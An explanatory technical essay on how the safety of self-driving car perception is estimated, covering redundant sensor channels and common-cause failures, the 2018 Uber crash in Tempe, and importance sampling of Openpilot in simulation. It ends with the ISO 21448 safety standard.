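Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a post by its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, starts with human drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million accidents with injuries. Assuming an average speed of 10 mph, Shashua gets one such accident per 50,000 hours of driving. (That speed seems low. At 30 mph, the rate would be one per 18,000 hours.) He then considers a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that each drive five hours a day. If they were ten times as safe as people, the fleet would have an accident every day, which he thinks no operator could bear.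 He therefore wants them to be 1,000 times as safe as people, with one accident per 50 million hours, or about one every 100 days across the fleet.

By the zero-failure calculation, demonstrating this would take 150 million accident-free hours. Mobileye has set similar targets elsewhere. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), in which the company first proposed separate channels, sets a target of one accident per billion hours. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020), written when Weast worked for Intel and Mobileye, sets a target of one dangerous sensing failure per 10 million hours.

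Weast's solution is to require only 10,000 hours between failures from each channel. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

The pair would then fail a tenth as often as the goal allows. Testing one channel to this standard takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a failure, which a hundred cars driving eight hours a day could finish in 38 days. The same cars would need about 1,000 years to show directly that the pair fails less than once in 100 million hours. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* makes the same comparison, between tens of thousands of hours and hundreds of millions.

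The calculation requires that each channel can drive the car alone. In many cars, the sensors complement each other instead. The camera might recognise a lorry while the radar measures its speed, so mud on the lens leaves the merged system without information it needs. Mobileye has built two development cars to test its approach, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone.

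The benefit also depends on how the car combines the channels. If it brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it hits an obstacle only when both miss it, but a false detection by either one makes it brake. Suppose each channel has one dangerous miss and one dangerous false detection per 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, a car using this rule misses an obstacle once in 100 million hours but brakes needlessly once in 5,000 hours. Weast regards needless braking as uncomfortable but safe as long as the drivers behind keep their distance, but many drivers follow too closely.

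The 2017 paper avoids this trade-off by using three channels and following the majority. Misses and false detections then both require two channels to be wrong, and each happens about once in 33 million hours. A majority vote works only for yes-or-no questions, so Mobileye uses another method for questions such as where the lane is. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of company slides, describes a primary system that produces an answer, a guardian that checks it, and a fallback system that takes over if the guardian rejects it. A wrong result again requires at least two of the three to fail.

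### Failures with a common cause

Shashua explains why he multiplies the probabilities by asking how likely it is that an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket crash simultaneously. Multiplying is reasonable for software bugs, since the phones run different programs. But a shared cause, such as their owner falling into a lake, could disable both phones at once, and multiplying would underestimate the chance of that.

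Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one condition makes supposedly separate components fail together. Let p be the probability that a channel fails in a given hour, and β the share of its failures that have a common cause and therefore affect the other channel too. The probability that both fail is then approximately

βp + p²

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive the same formula with the correlation between the channels' failures in place of β. For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, it gives:

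| Share of failures with a common cause | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

If one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the pair fails a hundred times as often as the multiplication implies. To meet Weast's goal of 10 million hours, the share of failures with a common cause must be below about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

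The figure of 100 million hours is somewhat arbitrary, because it counts two failures as simultaneous if they happen in the same hour. If each failure lasts one second, independent failures would overlap only about once in 180 billion hours. Common-cause failures affect both channels at the same moment, so using shorter intervals doesn't make them rarer. In practice, the reliability of the pair therefore depends almost entirely on β.

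Separate tests provide almost no information about β. A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours is expected to fail three times in 30,000 hours, and three failures can't show whether one in 1,100 has a common cause. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below β takes about 3/β failures of one channel, none of which the other shares. At one failure per 1/p hours, this requires

3/β × 1/p = 3/(βp) hours

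Since βp is the rate of common-cause failures, testing the pair directly for such failures would take the same amount of driving. For a share of 0.09%, that is about 33 million hours. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the confidence interval for a correlation.

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimate that, on their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a car's perception is safe enough for German roads would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent channels would need only 52 million images, or about €40 million at the same price per image. But if the channels had a correlation of 0.01, which Gottschalk and colleagues call extremely weak, they would need 37 billion images, costing about €29 billion.

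The 2017 paper allows the channels' failures to be correlated, but assumes that two channels fail together at most c times as often as independent channels would, where c is a constant. If each channel fails with probability at most p, and three channels take a majority vote, the probability of a dangerous miss or false detection is at most 6cp². If c is 1, meeting the target of one in a billion hours requires each channel to fail less than once in about 77,000 hours, which agrees with the paper's estimate that around 100,000 test examples would be enough.

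But the paper gives no value for c, and c is unlikely to stay constant as the channels improve. In the example with 1% common-cause failures, c is about 100. If engineers made each channel ten times as reliable and the common-cause share stayed at 1%, c would rise to about 1,000. The pair would then become only ten times as reliable, rather than the hundred times obtained by multiplying the two improvements.

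The paper's reason for expecting a low c is that the sensors have different physical weaknesses. Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, whereas metal objects can interfere with radar but not with a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it makes the camera miss objects, while the lidar may report objects that aren't there because its light reflects off droplets. This is a good argument that fog causes fewer joint misses than one might expect. It doesn't rule out other causes of joint misses, such as a strip of tyre rubber on a dark road, which is hard for a camera to see and may reflect little laser light or radar.

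The channels can also share weaknesses unrelated to physics. If both use the same map, an error in the map can cause errors in both. Training data can have a similar effect. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe generating training labels automatically, using a powerful sensor such as a lidar. If the labels for the camera network come from a lidar, the network may learn to ignore the objects that lidar misses.

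### From a perception error to a crash

Weast's figure of 10,000 hours covers only dangerous perception errors, and would be unrealistic if it included all of them. A car that fails to notice something 50 metres from the road may still drive exactly as it should. Mobileye goes further and defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. Far fewer failures meet this definition, but identifying them requires working out what the car would have done if it had perceived the scene correctly.

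*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Intel and Mobileye researchers, proposes a way to do this. (MTBF stands for mean time between failures.) It divides errors into two types. A Type I error makes a situation look more dangerous than it is, for example when the car detects an obstacle that doesn't exist. A Type II error makes it look less dangerous than it is, for example when the car misses a vehicle or overestimates its distance.

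Either type counts as safety-relevant only if it changes the car's decision about whether to make an emergency manoeuvre. The model takes that decision from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules by Mobileye that specifies, among other things, how far a car must stay behind the one in front. If the rules require 50 metres, errors in measuring the distance have the following effects:

| Real distance | Perceived distance | What the car does | Safety-relevant? |
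|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 60 m | Fails to brake when it should | Yes, Type II |
| 40 m | 45 m | Brakes, as it should | No |
| 70 m | 90 m | Drives on, as it should | No |
| 70 m | 45 m | Brakes when it needn't | Yes, Type I |

The 20-metre error in the third row is harmless, but an error of the same size in the first row could cause a crash. A test of average accuracy would give both errors the same weight.

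A safety-relevant error still needs a dangerous traffic situation to cause a crash. A car that misses the vehicle ahead won't hit it if that vehicle is pulling away. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the hourly rates of the two error types, and s₁ and s₂ the shares of driving time in which an error of each type would cause a crash. The crash rate is then

λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂

Oboril and colleagues estimated these shares from drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They left out Type I errors because, in that traffic, a false alarm would have serious consequences only if it lasted more than a second and caused hard braking. At 130 km/h, even a one-second false alarm would cause a serious injury only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away.

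The estimate for Type II errors counts time spent behind a braking vehicle, or behind a slower one that the car could reach within five seconds. Cars spent 31% of their time in these situations at 80 to 100 km/h, but 12% at 130 to 180 km/h. Weighted by how often cars drove at each speed, the average was about 20%, so about one in five severe misses would lead to a crash. Human drivers have one accident with serious or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours on German motorways. To match them, a self-driving car could have at most one severe miss per 26,000 hours.

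Oboril and colleagues also tried the model on a published lidar detector, using 1.4 hours of recordings from a different dataset. The detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 images in total. They counted each image as a separate error and estimated one serious crash per 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would give one per 2.3 hours, but that estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on only three events. They present the result as an illustration of the method, using an academic detector that finds only about 90% of objects.

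The model multiplies error rates by the share of driving time spent in dangerous situations, which assumes that errors are no more common in those situations than at other times. This is an independence assumption, like the one about the channels, and it is doubtful for similar reasons. Heavy spray, for example, can hide a vehicle from a camera and also make that vehicle's driver brake. If misses are three times as frequent during the dangerous 20% of driving time as during the rest, the crash rate is about twice what the model predicts.

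A related model by Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, also includes hazards that the car notices late. From the same motorway recordings, the researchers estimated that hazards last about four seconds on average, so a two-second delay could use up half the time available. They acknowledge that hazards a car overlooks at first may differ in kind from those it notices immediately, but their model doesn't explore this.

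### The label changes in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The following week, Shashua wrote in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that the police video seemed to show how hard it is even to detect and classify objects. The NTSB's investigation later found that the car's software had detected her early but repeatedly misclassified her.

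The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away, and labelled her a vehicle. The label then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before becoming "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it sometimes treated her as stationary and sometimes as moving along the neighbouring lane, although she was walking steadily into the car's path. It detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator, who was supposed to supervise the car, had been looking at her phone.

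A test that counts missed objects would have recorded no miss here, but by Oboril and colleagues' definition this was a Type II error, because the software underestimated the danger and failed to brake. At 44 mph on a dry road, the formula used by Vassilev and colleagues gives a stopping distance of about 46 metres, which the car covered in 2.4 seconds. A correct prediction within the first three seconds after detection would have left enough room for a comfortable stop. The same label changes would probably have made no difference for a parked lorry beside the road.

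Weast argues that a car can tolerate changes in an object's label if it always assumes the worst behaviour that is reasonable for the object, whatever the label. This might have helped in Tempe, provided the car kept track of Herzberg's position and speed.

Radar and lidar had both detected her, so a second sensor alone wouldn't have helped. The error was in the software that processed their data. A separate channel with its own tracking and prediction software might have made a different decision. The car had a limited version of such a channel, an automatic emergency brake installed by its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber had disabled it when Uber's system was driving.

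### Estimating misses from disagreement

When two channels disagree about whether an object exists, at least one is wrong, so counting disagreements gives some information about errors without anyone having to label the scene. Berk and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have developed statistical methods for estimating the error rates of car sensors in this way, some of which appear in Berk's doctoral thesis, *Safety Assessment of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (2019).

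The simplest version is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish in a pond. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the pond. For two sensing channels that find n₁ and n₂ objects, with m objects found by both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that a car passes 1,000 objects. The first channel finds 980, the second finds 970, and both find the same 955. Together they find 980 + 970 − 955 = 995 different objects, so the true number missed by both is 5. The car doesn't know this, but it can calculate

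980 × 970 / 955 ≈ 995.4

and conclude that both channels missed about 0.4 objects. The estimate is too low by a factor of about 13.

The formula assumes that an object missed by one channel is no harder than any other for the second channel to find. In this example, the first channel misses 2% of objects and the second misses 3%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same object 0.6 times in 1,000. Both actually miss the same object 5 times in 1,000, although the correlation between their misses is only about 0.18.

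The method estimates each channel's own miss rate more accurately. The first channel finds 955 of the 970 objects that the second channel finds, which suggests that it misses 1.5%, while its true miss rate is 2%. A developer could use this estimate to notice that a channel has become worse after a software update. However, the safety of the pair depends on how often both channels miss the same object, and the method's estimate of that is far off.

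A third channel can reveal some of the objects that both of the others missed. Suppose it finds 80% of all objects, regardless of whether the other two find them. We would then expect it to find 4 of the 5 that both missed. That is 4 joint misses among the 800 objects it finds, or 0.5%, which gives the correct estimate of 5 in 1,000. But if the third channel has the same weakness as the first two, it may find none of the 5, and the estimate would again be close to zero.

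False detections cause a different problem, because when only one channel reports an object, either the other channel has missed it or the object doesn't exist, and somebody has to find out which. The four objects found only by the third channel in the example would look the same as four false detections. The software also has to decide whether two reports refer to the same object, which is difficult in a crowd of pedestrians.

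Disagreement can also reveal errors within a single type of sensor. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) compared a detector's results for the left and right images from a stereo camera, and for successive images from the same camera. If the detector found a car in one image but not where it should appear in the other, they flagged a possible miss. A second program, trained on images from a video game, then predicted which flags marked real misses.

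On real street scenes, with successive images and the best of three detectors, the second program achieved an average precision of 0.94, where 1 would mean that it ranked every real miss above every false flag. Treating every flag as a miss gave 0.87. This is an easy way to find examples worth labelling, but it doesn't measure the miss rate, because a car that the detector misses in every image is never flagged, even though it is more dangerous than one that the detector loses for a tenth of a second.

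Several other errors produce no disagreement between the channels. Both may report the same false object, or put a real one in the wrong place because they share a faulty map. An object hidden behind a lorry is invisible to every sensor on the car. If all the sensors detect a pedestrian, as radar and lidar did in Tempe, comparing detections doesn't reveal that the software has predicted her path wrongly.

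### How often channels fail together

The best available measurements of correlated errors come from image classifiers rather than road sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to classify CIFAR-10 images. When both networks in a pair learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for CIFAR-10. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Giving the two networks different designs had almost no effect on the correlations.

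Each separately trained network was wrong on about 10% of the images of letters. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, so both were wrong on about 6%. If this correlation applied to two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, they would fail together about once in 17,000 hours, and the second channel would add very little safety.

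The correlation was close to 1 among the eighth of the images where the networks were most confident, and about 0.25 among the eighth where they were least confident. When the networks were confident and wrong, they were almost always wrong together. Incorrect labels may explain part of this, because if both networks correctly read a mislabelled letter, the test counts two errors.

Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation more than changing the networks did, but not enough to save much testing. They then trained networks to make different errors, which lowered the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate.

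The results probably overstate the problem for cars, because a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit do. Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings don't directly apply to such sensors. Their networks also made errors on at least 9% of images, so the experiments can't show how rare failures behave. But Mobileye's argument depends on a correlation below 0.001, and these experiments give no reason to expect one that low.

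None of the Mobileye documents described above reports how often the two channels have failed together on the road. The company collects data from driver-assistance systems over billions of miles, but in 2017 it noted that few cars carry lidar. Mobileye can use recordings from cars without lidar to test the camera channel, but not to check whether a radar-lidar channel would have failed at the same moment.

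Other engineers are more cautious about relying on a second channel. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also recommends a majority vote between sensor channels, and describes a similar design in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which switches to a safe fallback path if at least two channels indicate danger. But the framework requires each channel to meet the integrity level it would need without the others. Under this rule, extra channels make the car safer, but a manufacturer cannot use them to justify a lower standard for each one.

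## Openpilot in simulation: estimating a rate by making failures common

A simulator records the true position of every object, so a miss can't go unnoticed, even if every sensor on the car misses the same object. Nobody gets hurt, and engineers can run many copies of the same software at once. But if the simulated traffic is realistic, dangerous failures are as rare as on the road, and most of the computing time goes into uneventful driving. Engineers can save much of that time by making failures more common and then correcting the count for that.

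Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used this approach in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to estimate how often Openpilot fails. Openpilot is Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system for highways. At the time, more than 4,500 cars had it and had driven more than 10 million miles with it. They estimated one failure in 1,250 miles. This estimate is for the 2019 software in a 2019 simulator, so it isn't a failure rate for Openpilot today.

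### A simulated highway

Norden and colleagues connected Openpilot to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each run, Openpilot shared a one-kilometre stretch of highway with five other cars for up to ten seconds. A list of 426 numbers defined the run, including the weather and the cars' starting positions and speeds. Most of them (404) were the weights of a neural network that had learned to imitate human drivers and controlled how the other cars drove.

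The researchers also had to specify how likely each combination of these numbers is in ordinary traffic. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. Time to collision is how long it would take two cars to touch if both kept their current speed and direction, so the count includes very near misses as well as crashes.

Plain simulation draws runs at random from ordinary traffic and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. If the failure probability is μ, the relative error after N runs is about

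1/√(Nμ)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 100 million runs. At ten seconds each, that is about 32 years of simulated driving.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. The engineer chooses a second distribution, called the proposal, in which dangerous scenes are more common, and runs N scenes from it. Each failure then counts not as 1 but as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of scene x in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. The estimated failure probability is

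(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

A scene that the proposal makes 1,000 times as common therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose that half of the proposal's runs fail, and that the different failures occur in the same proportions as in ordinary traffic. If the true failure probability is one in a million, every failed run has a weight of two in a million. With 50 failures in 100 runs, the estimate is

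50 × 0.000002 / 100 = 0.000001

The number of failures will vary by chance by about 5, a relative error of 10%. These 100 runs are as informative as 100 million plain ones.

Designing such a proposal requires knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system can also fail in a second, equally likely way that the proposal never reaches. The true failure probability is now two in a million, but the 100 runs still give an estimate of one in a million, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. After 10,000 runs, the interval narrows to between 0.98 and 1.02 in a million, but the estimate is still half the true probability.

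The formula is valid only if the proposal gives every possible failure some chance of occurring. An engineer can meet this condition by drawing one run in ten from ordinary traffic. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. But in 99,999 out of 100,000 experiments with 100 runs, the second failure would not occur, and the estimate would be about half the true value. In the remaining experiment, that failure would occur once, with a weight of 10, and the estimated failure probability would be 10%.

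Engineers often check an estimate by looking at how much the weighted results vary, but this check uses the same runs, so it can't reveal failures that are missing from them. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes how a sampler can produce many failures with moderate weights, and so look reliable, while the estimate is far too low. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that an estimate is likely to pass the check within a certain number of runs, however hard the problem is. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, propose estimating bounds on the failure probability instead. Their method trains a neural network to recognise where failures occur, but that network also has to learn from simulated runs.

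A better check is to compare the estimate with an independent one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used importance sampling to estimate how often AI agents take rare actions. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent estimates. For a driving simulator, the obvious independent check is plain simulation, but this takes too many runs unless failures are fairly common.

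### The estimate for Openpilot

There were 426 numbers to vary, too many to design a good proposal by hand. Norden and colleagues began with multilevel splitting, which approaches the failures in stages. They ran 450 ordinary scenes, ranked them by time to collision and discarded the safest. They replaced those with copies of the more dangerous scenes and changed the copies at random, in a way that kept the scenes in their natural proportions. They repeated this until the scenes reached the failure threshold.

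The failure probability is the product of the shares that survive each stage. If half survived each stage, a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take about 13 stages, since 2¹³ is roughly 8,000. Estimating a share of one half takes few runs, so the method needs far fewer runs in total than plain simulation. However, it can miss a type of failure if none of the starting scenes leads towards it.

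The researchers then trained a normalizing flow on the failures they had found. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can generate similar examples and calculate the probability of generating each one, which importance sampling requires. When they sampled from the flow, the most dangerous events were about 1,000 times as common as in plain simulation. Including the runs spent on splitting, the whole method needed about a hundredth as many runs as plain simulation for the same precision. Splitting alone reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten, but for common events it was less efficient than plain simulation.

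About 1 run in 10,000 failed. At an average of 20 metres per second, 10,000 ten-second runs cover 2,000 kilometres, or about 1,250 miles. The researchers compared the splitting estimates with roughly 160,000 plain runs. At the estimated rate, those would include about 16 failures, a count compatible with any rate from one failure in 770 miles to one in 2,200. Checking a one-in-a-million failure rate equally well would take 16 million runs.

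This range leaves out the uncertainty from the assumed weather. Based on the distributions in the study's appendix, it rained in about 42% of the runs, and the sun was always up. To use invented figures, if three quarters of the failures happened in rain and it really rains 7% of the time, the failure rate would be about one in 2,400 miles. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search method can correct for an unrealistic simulator.

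At one failure in 1,250 miles, the 10 million real miles would have included about 8,000 failures, but Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Supervising drivers may have prevented most of the crashes. Radar, which most of the cars had but CARLA could not simulate, may have done the same. The simulator may also have exaggerated the rate. Mileage from a driverless fleet like Waymo's would be a clearer check, because no driver corrects the errors.

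### Failures in rain and direct sun

The failures fell into four groups, according to whether there was sun or rain and whether the difference in speed between the cars was small or large. In direct sunlight and heavy rain, the perception component's estimates of the cars ahead and the lane boundaries became very uncertain. In one run, with the sun shining into the camera, Openpilot did not detect the car ahead and drove into it. In another, rain made it misjudge the lane boundaries. The typical failure in rain was twice as likely as the typical failure in sun, but this ratio also depends on the assumed weather.

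The planning software also contributed to at least one of the crashes in direct sun. The perception component correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but its best estimate of that position had moved well forward. The planner relied on this estimate without allowing enough for the uncertainty, and the vehicle accelerated into the car ahead. Testing either component alone could easily have missed this failure, because the perception component gave a suitable warning and the planner's route would have been safe if the estimate had been right.

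### Rendered images

Testing the complete system in simulation means feeding its vision network rendered images. These differ from camera images in texture, light and noise, and differences that a person would hardly notice can change a network's output. Its error rate on rendered images may therefore be higher or lower than on the road.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. They distinguish false alarms, which are failures that happen only in the simulator, from false confidence, which arises when failures that happen in reality don't appear in the simulator. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence makes the estimated failure rate too low. Running more simulations doesn't correct the estimate, because it reduces only the random error.

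Openpilot's simulated crashes in rain and sun could be false alarms. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in glare and fog makes such failures plausible, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

### Simulating errors instead of images

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) replace the perception component with a perception error model, a statistical model that takes a description of the scene and gives the probability that the component will detect an object. They use no rendered images, arguing that a simulation doesn't have to look real as long as the simulated component makes errors in the same situations as the real one.

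To fit the model, they ran an obstacle detector on real street images from the public KITTI dataset and recorded whether it found each of 37,498 labelled obstacles. The model predicts detection from the obstacle's type, position, angle and how much of it is hidden. They then simulated a car driving at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind another car that suddenly brakes. Each run had 100 time steps, and in each step the model determined whether the car detected the one ahead.

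| Method | Runs that crashed | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | None |
| Proposal with a fixed 50% chance of detection | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| The same proposal with more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The adaptive proposal learned from earlier runs to make misses more likely mainly when the cars were close together. The fixed proposal caused more crashes, but through combinations of misses that would almost never occur naturally. If the adaptive estimate is about right, the estimate from 100 runs of the fixed proposal is too low by a factor of about 10³³. Yet the fixed proposal's estimate has the smaller relative error bar, at 18% compared with 76% for the adaptive one.

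A result by Chatterjee and Diaconis, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) develops further, explains the gap. An accurate estimate takes about e^D runs, where D is the average of ln(p(x)/(μq(x))) over failures in their natural proportions. From the published figures, ln p(x) is about −41.6 for a typical crash, ln μ is −32.9, and ln q(x) is −69.3 for 100 fifty-fifty detections. This gives

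D ≈ −41.6 + 32.9 + 69.3 ≈ 61

The fixed proposal would therefore need roughly 10²⁶ runs, even though three quarters of them end in a crash. Plain simulation would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ runs to produce one crash.

Even a perfect sampler could only find the crash probability implied by the error model, and that model is based on little information about rare errors. The detector found more than 90% of obstacles, so the data contained fewer than 3,750 misses, each in a single image. The model produces longer failures by combining these ordinary misses. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that misses 1% of the time and causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle in 20 successive images. The probability of that is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

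But misses in successive images are not independent. If one vehicle in a million were so unusual that the detector always missed it, the crash probability would be at least one in a million, or 200 million times the adaptive estimate. A dataset of 37,498 obstacles would probably contain no such vehicle.

Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the model leaves out weather, time of day and false detections, and that their estimates depend on its probabilities being accurate. *EMPERROR* (2024) presents a more flexible model that also generates false detections and position errors, but it is designed to find plausible worst cases for planning software. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that the danger of a simulated perception error was directly related to how long it lasted. Fitting an error model to long errors would require recordings of them, which are scarce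 because long errors, like crashes, are rare.

### Finding failures and adding up their probabilities

Many simulation methods look for failures without estimating a rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates finding a failure, or the most likely failure, from estimating the total probability of failure. The most likely failure can be a poor guide to the total, because there may be a vast number of less likely ones.

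Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a scenario where another vehicle merges close to it. They added random errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. Under plain simulation, a simple textbook driving model crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs.

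Two search methods did find crashes. Adaptive stress testing trains a program to find the most likely position errors that cause a crash. It caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the crashes tended to follow a single pattern. The second method, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous errors, caused nine crashes in 300 runs. These crashes were more varied and resulted from more likely errors. By the researchers' criteria, four of the nine were physically unavoidable for the truck, and the other five were planner failures.

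Neither percentage is a crash rate, because the methods selected errors to cause crashes, as in Sadeghi and colleagues' search for harmful perception errors. The plain runs put an upper bound of about 0.15% on the crash rate, but only for this scenario and the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues chose an error distribution meant as an upper limit, rather than measuring a real sensor's errors, and argue that a truck whose sensors stay within it should be at least as safe.

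That argument doesn't cover errors that persist. The crashes required errors that kept pushing the vehicle's perceived position to the left, which is very improbable under the assumption that errors are independent from one moment to the next. A slightly misaligned sensor could have smaller errors that are all in the same direction, and might be more dangerous.

Counting the failures found in a search can also mislead because many may be duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios in which only four were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect the car's driving. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners report that they already use methods similar to multilevel splitting, but that scenarios with many variables remain a major limitation.

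### Rebuilt scenes and road data

Developers can now build simulations from recordings of real drives, which narrows the gap between rendered and real images. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) rebuilds recorded streets from many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs and renders camera images from them. In a test, the same driving software drove recorded routes twice, once using perception results from the real drive and once running its own perception component on the rendered images. The car's drift from the original path was similar in both cases. This is good evidence that the simulation matches real driving in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show that rare errors will match.

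Generative models can also create new scenes or make rendered images look more like photographs. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of driving tests in CARLA, cites such work as progress but doesn't claim that its own results transfer to the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a learned simulator can match recorded drives and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path, which may happen just before a crash. Realistic images also don't show how often a car will encounter the conditions they depict, such as a snowstorm.

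Comparing the same drives on the road and in simulation gives more direct evidence. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how close a car came to other vehicles at 138 intersections, both on the road and in a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. They also had simulations of 781 other intersections. Their method essentially takes the average from all the simulations and corrects it by the average difference between simulation and road. The result was as precise as an average from about 807 real drives.

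The saving depends on the correlation between the two measurements, which was 0.995. The correlation may be this high partly because a crowded intersection is crowded in both versions. For a walking robot's speed errors, the correlation was 0.07, and the basic method saved almost nothing.

Luo and colleagues estimate averages and leave rare failures to future work. There were no crashes in 138 paired drives, so the zero-failure bound is about 2%. Even if the simulator were perfect and all 919 intersections counted as real ones, the bound would be about 0.3%. Openpilot's estimated rate is 1 failure in 10,000 runs. At that rate, it would take about 30,000 paired drives to see three failures on the road and check whether the simulator reproduces them.

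## Safety standards: what an assessor accepts when the rate is unknown

Test sets, fleet records, redundant sensors and simulation all leave the failure rate of a perception component uncertain, but an assessor still has to decide whether a car with that component may go on sale. Safety standards describe the evidence the assessor should expect from the manufacturer.

The main standard for accidental perception failures in cars is ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a loose cable or a programming error. A camera that can't see into a low sun falls under ISO 21448 instead, because it works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the scene. ISO 21448 also covers gaps in the specification, for example when a car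 can't process an uncommon road sign because nobody thought to include it.

In ISO's example, a car's automatic emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the perception component's low accuracy.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard divides the scenarios a car could meet into four areas, depending on whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

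| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian at noon on a dry road | A pedestrian in front of a low sun |
| Unknown | Scenes nobody has considered that the car handles well | Scenes nobody has considered that the car handles badly |

Developers can deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the car or restricting its use, but they have to find the unknown ones first. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), for example, describes a simulation that generates obstacle layouts and flags those in which the navigation software breaks its safety limits. However, a list of the hazards found doesn't show how many remain.

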